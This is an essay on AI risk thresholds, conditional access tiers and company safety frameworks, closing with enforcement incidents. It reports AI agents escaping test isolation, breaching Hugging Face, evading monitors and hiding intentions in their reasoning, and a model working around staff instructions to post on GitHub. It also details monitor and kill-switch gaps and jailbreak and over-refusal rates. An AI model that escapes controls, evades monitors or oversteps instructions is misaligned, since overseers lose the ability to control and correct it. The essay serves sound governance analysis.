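A safety margin starts from a level at which a model counts as dangerous, such as completing 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours. Koessler and colleagues propose setting that level by working backwards from how much harm to allow. If a committee picked it by judgement, nobody could say how much harm it allows, or whether the limit for hacking is as strict as the one for pathogens.

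### From a tolerable risk to a capability

In this method, a regulator or company first sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given harm. It then builds a risk model, which is a threat model with an estimate for each step. Finally, it sets the threshold at the capability level where the estimated risk exceeds the limit under given safeguards. The required precautions are the extra safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to decide which general requirements power plants must meet.

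A risk limit has to specify which harms count, where, and over what period. Aviation regulators count accidents per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators count them per reactor-year. In the US nuclear industry, the limit for individuals covers people within 1 mile of a plant, and the limit for society covers the population within 50 miles. A hosted model has no such radius, since its users can attack a computer anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies, but point out that it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

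The total risk allowed also depends on how many hazards each limit covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. Similarly, a regulator that gives each of ten AI developers its own limit allows ten times the risk it would if all ten shared one limit of the same size.

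Regulators usually choose the number by copying another industry. Many accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual, but they agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For a hazardous-materials accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability varies by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million in British rules on transport to one in 100 billion in Swiss rules on fixed installations.

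Many industries set two limits on risk. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Cyberattacks happened before AI, so a limit on them should apply to the increase that a model causes. Koessler and colleagues want that increase measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The right baseline is less clear. If each company may assume that its competitors will release something just as dangerous, every company can call its own contribution small.

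### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants no more than 0.01 successful attacks of a certain type a year, or one a century, from any one model. All the numbers in this example are invented. The formula is

yearly risk = users × share with harmful intent × chance of success × share of attempts not blocked

It assumes that each harmful user makes one attempt a year. One user in a million is harmful, so 100 million users make 100 attempts a year.

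| Deployment | Users | Chance of success | Share not blocked | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 100 million | 0.00001 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| Agent tools | 100 million | 0.01 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Vetted users with stronger tools | 2,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Released weights | 100 million | 0.01 | 100% | 1 |

The model's weights are the same in every row. Chat is at one hundredth of the limit, agent tools are at ten times the limit, and released weights are at 100 times the limit. The last row uses the success rate for agent tools because anyone who downloads the weights can attach tools to them.

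Strictly, the formula gives an expected number of attacks, which is almost the same as the probability of at least one attack when the number is small. For the released weights, an expected number of 1 means about a 63% chance of at least one attack in the year.

The vetted users have the strongest tools and no filter, yet their risk is one-fiftieth of the limit. At a rate of one attacker per million people, a group of 2,000 includes 0.002 attackers on average. Even if every attack succeeded, the yearly risk would be 0.002, so no level of this capability would cross the threshold in that deployment.

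That result depends on the vetting keeping harmful groups out. If one harmful group a year got in, as an unauthorised group reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview, it would add 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the risk, ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to keep the yearly chance of a harmful group getting in below about 10%.

A drafter finds the capability threshold by fixing the deployment conditions and solving for the chance of success. For a public model with agent tools and a filter that stops 90% of attempts, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ (100 × 0.1) = 0.001. For released weights, it is 0.01 ÷ 100 = 0.0001.

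### When a guess is wrong

Because the formula multiplies its four terms, a tenfold error in any one term produces a tenfold error in the result.

| Deployment | Ten times lower | Estimate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Agent tools | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Vetted users with stronger tools | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Released weights | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

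One such error can put agent tools exactly on the limit of 0.01, but it doesn't move any deployment across it. Two errors in the same direction can bring any deployment to the limit or past it. Two upward errors would raise chat to 0.01 and the vetted users to 0.02, while two downward errors would lower agent tools to 0.001 and released weights to 0.01.

Two errors of that size are easy to make. The share of harmful users is probably the least accurate of the four estimates, and no single organization has the information to improve it. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and how skilled they are.

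Testers can measure the share of attempts not blocked, but the share of attackers who get through can be higher. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to jailbreak it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase and try again. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attacker gets ten independent tries, 65% of attackers get through at least once, and the risk from agent tools rises from 0.1 to 0.65. The developer therefore needs to know how many tries attackers get before it closes their accounts.

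The terms also depend on one another. A more capable model has a higher chance of success and may also get past safeguards that stopped its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Raising the chance of success in the formula while leaving the blocked share at 90% may therefore underestimate the risk from the better model.

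The formula also works without a malicious user. For a model that might misbehave on its own, a drafter can replace users with runs, and harmful intent with the share of runs in which the model oversteps its task. That share can be far above one in a million. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra made no such attempts in the same test. If a company made 1,000 runs like Sol's, 90% of the attempts were stopped, and the rest each had a 0.01 chance of success, the expected number of break-ins would be 1,000 × 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.56. That is 56 times the limit, even if the company has no customers yet.

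The choice of limit may matter most. One attack a century might be tolerable if each attack closed an office for a day. If each killed 1,000 people, even the loosest limit in other industries would be 10,000 times stricter than one a century, and chat alone would exceed that limit by a factor of 100.

### Why the estimate should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues still see good reasons to do the calculation. It puts different hazards on one scale, so a company does not spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a large one. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to rationalize a risk as acceptable once it has a model to sell. Because a risk limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, the company is free to find better or cheaper ones.

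The risk estimate is too unreliable to be the only basis for the decision, because there are few past incidents to learn from and assessors have to rely on risk models and expert judgement. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce the low figure it wants and use mathematics to make it look rigorous. One remedy is to split the estimate among assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate the AI's effect on planning, another its effect on acquiring the pathogen, and others its effect on producing, preparing and releasing it.

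The paper therefore recommends considering risk estimates alongside expert judgement and safe-design principles such as redundancy. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too loose, if the capability has large benefits or there is good reason to distrust the estimate. This discretion is sensible if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could use it as an excuse to keep a loose threshold, so someone outside the company should see the estimate and the reasons for overriding it.

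The worked example supports using estimates in this limited way. Nobody knows whether one user in a million is harmful or one in ten thousand, but the same unknown fraction appears in the rows for chat and for agent tools, so it cancels when a drafter compares them. In the example, agent tools are 1,000 times riskier than chat whatever that fraction is. The formula is therefore better for ranking deployment conditions than for setting the level, because comparisons between deployments are more reliable than any single total.

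### From one threshold to several grades

A single threshold divides models into two groups, but a drafter can use the same calculation to divide them into several grades. Each grade is a range of capability, paired with the widest deployment that keeps the risk within the limit. With the invented numbers, the grades would be as follows.

| Chance of success with agent tools | Widest deployment within the limit |
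|---|---|
| Up to 0.0001 | Released weights |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | Public access with tools, 90% of attempts blocked |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Public access with tools, 99% of attempts blocked |
| Above 0.01 | Tools for vetted users only |

The model in the example, at 0.01, is at the top of the third grade. A regulator that wanted a tenfold safety margin would divide every boundary by ten, which would move the model into the last grade. Its developer could still offer it to the public as a chat service, where the risk was 0.001 even after one tenfold error.

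Testers could not measure the lowest boundary directly. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $5 million. This is one practical reason to define grades by what a model can do, such as the hardest task it completes, and to use success rates only to assign tasks to grades.

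### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI grades models in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A category qualifies only if it could cause harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the criteria resemble the questions about noticing and reversing harm that help a drafter choose between a fixed and a conditional limit.

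A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical one creates an unprecedented danger. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert make a new threat comparable to the worst known pathogens, or do all the laboratory work itself if someone connected it to the equipment.

The High threshold mainly governs deployment, while the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if there are no plans to deploy the model. The calculation for internal runs supports this distinction, since the expected number of break-ins exceeded the limit before the model had any users.

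The High level has exceptions. OpenAI requires security controls during development for every High model, and a High cyber model also needs safeguards against misalignment before staff use it at large scale. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that security controls are the only requirement for High self-improvement.

The same commentary notes that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, only committed the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later, after judging that its new safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore decided what its top grade required while it had a model in that grade and a commercial interest in releasing it. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting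 limits in advance to avoid that position.

Version 1 had two lower grades, Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, acknowledges that they restricted nothing, since everyone agreed that a company could release a Medium model. But it describes their removal as a loss because they helped people compare models on a continuous scale. Recent events strengthen that argument. OpenAI deployed its first High cyber model in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Six months is a short time to design safeguards for the next grade, and a lower grade would have given earlier warning.

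OpenAI promised that the framework rewrite it announced in August would better reflect both models' future capabilities and "the environments in which they operate". In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the type that aviation and nuclear companies use, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorted protections by stage. Researchers contain a model in an isolated environment, staff use comes with alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release comes with protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

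OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the compute thresholds in the law. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader who hears that a model is "covered" needs to know which document is meant.

### Tracked and critical levels at Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) grades capability levels by the severity of the harm. A model at a critical capability level could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at tracked levels, and must also write a safety case at critical levels.

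The company sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level as a safety margin. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. Cyber, the hazard that has grown fastest, has a critical level but no lower, tracked level.

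Google considers deployment conditions when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. These are roughly the terms of the formula in the worked example. Google also states that small private deployments may carry substantially less risk than large public ones, and it may skip the full capability assessment for a release to a few trusted testers. In effect these are conditional thresholds, but Google's framework gives no figure for "small".

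Google may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can treat the added risk of its own release as low. Koessler and colleagues feared this reasoning, in which every company justifies its own releases by pointing to the others, though each release may add little risk on its own.

Google's framework requires less during development than OpenAI's Critical grade does. For misuse, which includes hacking, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Only security measures, which protect the weights against theft, apply at every stage. The cyber level alone would not have required deployment safeguards for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face,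 because they were still in internal testing.

### Anthropic's change from levels to arguments

Anthropic used to organise its policy around AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions. The policy's third version, which took effect in February 2026, instead calls for a strong argument that a developer has contained the risk. For a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, for instance, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the name of one level, promising to keep its "ASL-3 protections", which include filters, access controls and monitoring for jailbreaks.

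A developer can make fuller use of deployment conditions in an argument than with a fixed level. It may rely on its small number of users, the absence of a tool or the speed of its monitoring, as long as it can show that the condition holds. The loose wording of the row on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings comes from the same approach. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information.

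The same revision weakened what the thresholds require. Anthropic had earlier promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the precautions it plans to take itself from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would take the lead. It will delay a highly capable model to meet the stricter standard if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Reaching a threshold therefore now obliges Anthropic to take some of these precautions only if other companies are behind it or are taking comparable care.

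### The same hazard on three scales

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so it is a good place to compare them.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The effect of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |
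| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety case |
| Google, automation | The model can do the work of any team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Still stronger security and a safety case |
| Anthropic | The model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | A strong argument that even state-backed teams and insiders could not use it to cause a catastrophe |

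If the companies measured from the same starting point, a tripling of the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the speed test for OpenAI's Critical grade. It might or might not cross Google's, which is worded as "substantially". The wording doesn't show which company tolerates more risk, because none has published the probability of harm its threshold allows. The grades also cover different hazards. Anthropic's table has no separate row for hacking, the one category in which OpenAI has declared a model Critical.

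### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, on how such thresholds should work. Researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey in autumn 2024, asking participants to rate their agreement with up to 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, using measures that could include deployment context as well as capability and compute. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and companies to disclose when a model crosses one.

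Participants were more sceptical about the people doing the measuring. They expected conflicts of interest, and thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, but they disagreed about how else to use it.

They also disagreed about how many thresholds there should be and whether open models need separate ones. In the worked example, released weights cross the limit at a tenth of the capability allowed for a filtered public model, which suggests that open models do need separate thresholds if each threshold is a single capability level. A conditional threshold can cover both types with one rule if loss of control over the weights is one of its conditions.

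The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a suitable tool. It had no question about this, and Schuett and colleagues warn that the questions it did have may have implied that thresholds were suitable. Some participants still raised doubts unprompted. The questionnaire also counted adequate mitigations as part of a capability threshold. Not everyone does, so two experts could have agreed with the same statement while imagining different tests.

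### A common scale

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the leading developers adopt common thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other tests. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can adequately monitor its model's behaviour.

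Common thresholds would address the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its commitments, since a careful company would no longer fall behind for taking precautions. But perplexity is a poor basis for them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Like training compute, perplexity does not reflect how a model is deployed. It could help identify which models need testing, but the thresholds would have to be based on tests of particular dangers. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

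## Enforcing the conditions on a hosted model

Someone has to make sure that people use a model only under the conditions attached to its grade. The developer of a hosted model can do much of this itself, because every request goes through its servers. One example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find and exploit software flaws for authorised security work. OpenAI's instructions for customers describe most of the checks, which work roughly as follows.

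1. An organisation applies. OpenAI reviews its identity, its security work and the use it has in mind, and approves a named organisation or workspace.
2. An administrator there switches the access on for particular staff or a particular project. It is off by default.
3. Each request sent through OpenAI's programming interface must carry that project's key and come from a network address on an approved list.
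4. Filters can still block a request, and the model can still refuse it.
5. Monitors look for actions that go beyond what the user has authority to do.
6. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can stop answering.

The first three checks establish who is asking, and the next two cover what they ask for and what the model does. None of the five proves that a target's owner has agreed to an attack on it. Customers may test other people's systems only with explicit permission, but OpenAI relies partly on customers' legal statements that they have it. Monitoring also requires records, so a customer who has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

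### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly in April, was the first big test of restricted access in 2026. Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain software that many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations were to get access at first.

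By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and getting them fixed had become harder than finding them. This limits what defenders gain from a head start, because attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is patched. Attackers would also have reason to steal a list of thousands of unpatched flaws.

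Anthropic later planned to expand the programme and shift its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws. It also released Claude Security, which scans code with Anthropic's public models, for organisations outside the programme. These organisations got a weaker model than the partners had, though many of them probably needed the help more than Apple or Google did.

### OpenAI's first access tiers

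To reach more defenders, OpenAI added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in April, so that users who passed stricter identity checks could use more powerful capabilities. The top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive work. In May, OpenAI released a limited preview of its successor, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

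The filters could flag ordinary defensive work by people outside the programme. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks GPT-5.5 to build a demonstration of a published flaw, which a defender might need for testing a repair. The standard version flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and invites the user to apply for trusted access.

Until June, approved organisations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. A new partner programme then let security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. This brought the tools to companies without their own security researchers. It also meant that people OpenAI had not vetted might benefit from the model or misuse it, because OpenAI had vetted only the vendor.

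### Astra and Daybreak

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, which covers unprecedented dangers, for its Astra model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, the company slowed work on the model, which Axios called possibly the first such delay by a leading developer over cyber risk.

Three days later, OpenAI released a different cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had graded High. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's framework governs capability and "does not govern who gets the keys". That week, OpenAI also reorganised its access programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered general models with fewer safeguards for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red added specialised models for people who develop and test attacks with the owner's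 permission.

The change was partly a response to complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured these refusals using a set of advanced requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a computer.

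| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this changed the response rate on these requests by only half a percentage point. Almost all the refusals came from the model's training, so OpenAI had to train a different model to remove them. The test provides little evidence about more routine defensive work, for which OpenAI recommends Blue. It also measures how often a model responds, not how well it does the job.

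Because fewer safeguards remained in the model, OpenAI relied more on controlling the accounts. From 1 September, individual members had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief would need as well as a password. OpenAI also urged but did not require customers to let an automatic reviewer check an agent's riskier actions before the agent took them.

On 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the companies involved. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly as its first Critical model, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

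OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also began monitoring every external use of Astra that involves tools, for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, among other things, but Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating intentions there.

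### GPT-6 Cyber and the November tiers

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI graded the model Critical and required members to get separate approval to use it.

| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
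| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

This is a conditional threshold that depends on both the model and the user, and it becomes stricter as the models improve. A Blue customer who switches from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol loses the reduced refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network in December with its safeguards off, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red.

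In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue. OpenAI had told Fortune that it would widen access to Astra's cyber capabilities through Blue, but almost three months later most Blue customers still had the standard version.

### Benefits and refusals

The case for giving defenders these models is strong. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of leading models, according to an engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Defenders can't search just once, because each new model may find flaws that the last one missed.

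GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and built working attacks for 948 of them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. Of the 948, 588 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, which is about $1,270 per working attack. A large criminal group could afford that, so the same figures also support restricting access.

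SpecterOps, the firm that helped AISI build its test network, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its chief technology officer told OpenAI that the model took less than a day on problems that earlier models had failed to solve over weeks. This is a customer's endorsement in a product announcement, but it gives some idea of how much a legitimate researcher can lose when a model refuses to help.

Customers with less access have a reasonable complaint. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. In another OpenAI test, which covered attacks on remote systems, Astra with Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test must have had about 20. That is too few to compare skill precisely, but enough to show that Blue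 gave no help with this kind of work.

Money is another barrier. OpenAI has promised $1 billion to help water utilities, electricity grid operators, community banks and others that could not otherwise afford its cyber tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the $1 billion consists of credits, access and training, not cash. A small water company may have nobody with the time to act on what a model finds.

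Both companies published counts of the flaws that defenders found. Neither gave a comparable count of the legitimate users it had refused or the attacks its restrictions had prevented. Prevented attacks would be very hard to estimate, but a regulator could at least ask how many legitimate users were refused. A developer can sample refused requests, check who made them, and work out how many it should have allowed.

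### How the conditions failed

The restrictions on users and on models have both failed. An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. Anthropic could vet its partners, but each partner or supplier that handles access brings in people the developer has never checked. OpenAI reduces this risk by requiring an administrator to switch on access for named staff, but this depends on the administrator keeping the list up to date.

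OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face in July, with no outsider involved, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately lowered. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they exploited weaknesses in research systems shared by several projects, opened unauthorised communication channels and eventually got into Hugging Face's systems. This was one of at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

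The main condition on these tests was isolation from the internet, but the models could get past the barriers that enforced it. The second safeguard was monitoring, which OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not apply to every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. There had been time to act. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and the next group of agents may behave differently or move faster.

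A less serious failure shows why checking one action at a time isn't enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of an experiment only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when their restricted environment blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then posted the results on GitHub.

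OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own entries. This did little harm, but closing the posting would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a company secret or an unpatched flaw.

In September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

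Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. A model it was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing firm misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A developer that sends a model to outside testers has to check their test environment as carefully as its own.

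### OpenAI's measures by November

OpenAI made its first changes in August. It paused one type of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools inside the company. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered, so a company under pressure to cut costs would have a reason to monitor less.

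After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since trained its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models use stored copies of web pages, which OpenAI considers sufficient for training and most tests. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not specified what would justify it.

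OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of these environments. The models have found ways to escape the virtual machines that isolate agents and to communicate with one another. OpenAI says it has addressed these problems. The cyber clause above requires a similar test before an operator may rely on such barriers. OpenAI has to keep repeating the test because a model still in training can become more capable than the models that tested its barriers.

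*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs that OpenAI introduced in November. Each job involving agents needs an approved safety case, and every job gets an identifying number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks that the number is still valid. To stop a job, staff or a monitoring system cancels its number, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused.

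This fixes a weakness, because stopping a job no longer depends on the job's own code. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August, an alert could take up to 30 minutes to arrive, and staff then had up to another 30 minutes to determine that it was false before they were expected to pause the activity. In the slowest case, an agent could keep running for about an hour before the 35 seconds began.

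Programs the agent has already started may keep running after the model stops answering. Control Room could not have switched off the outside chatbot that the model reached in September, since another company may run such a service. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many of the alerts were false.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The model gets wider access at each stage, so safety depends more on its own good behaviour.

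Treating staff use as a separate stage covers use that a rule triggered only by release would miss. The reviews seem to have had some effect, since OpenAI said it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Still, OpenAI sets those standards, conducts the reviews and gains from the release. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the decisions, but the wording does not guarantee that they will examine every one.

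Outside evaluators could help enforce these conditions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research and METR, and offered them access to internal models, data and monitoring systems. California was suing the company at the time, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control".

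In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are workable for a first attempt but would be inadequate as the only outside check on whether a condition holds.

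### A proposal for public access tiers

One company sets Daybreak's tiers and can change them at any time. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (autumn 2026), Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation propose that independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should define access tiers for all developers.

Tier 1 is for learning. Its systems have deliberately limited capability, and anyone may use them anonymously or download the weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its registration and monitoring become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use them, their use is recorded, and the developer must not release the weights.

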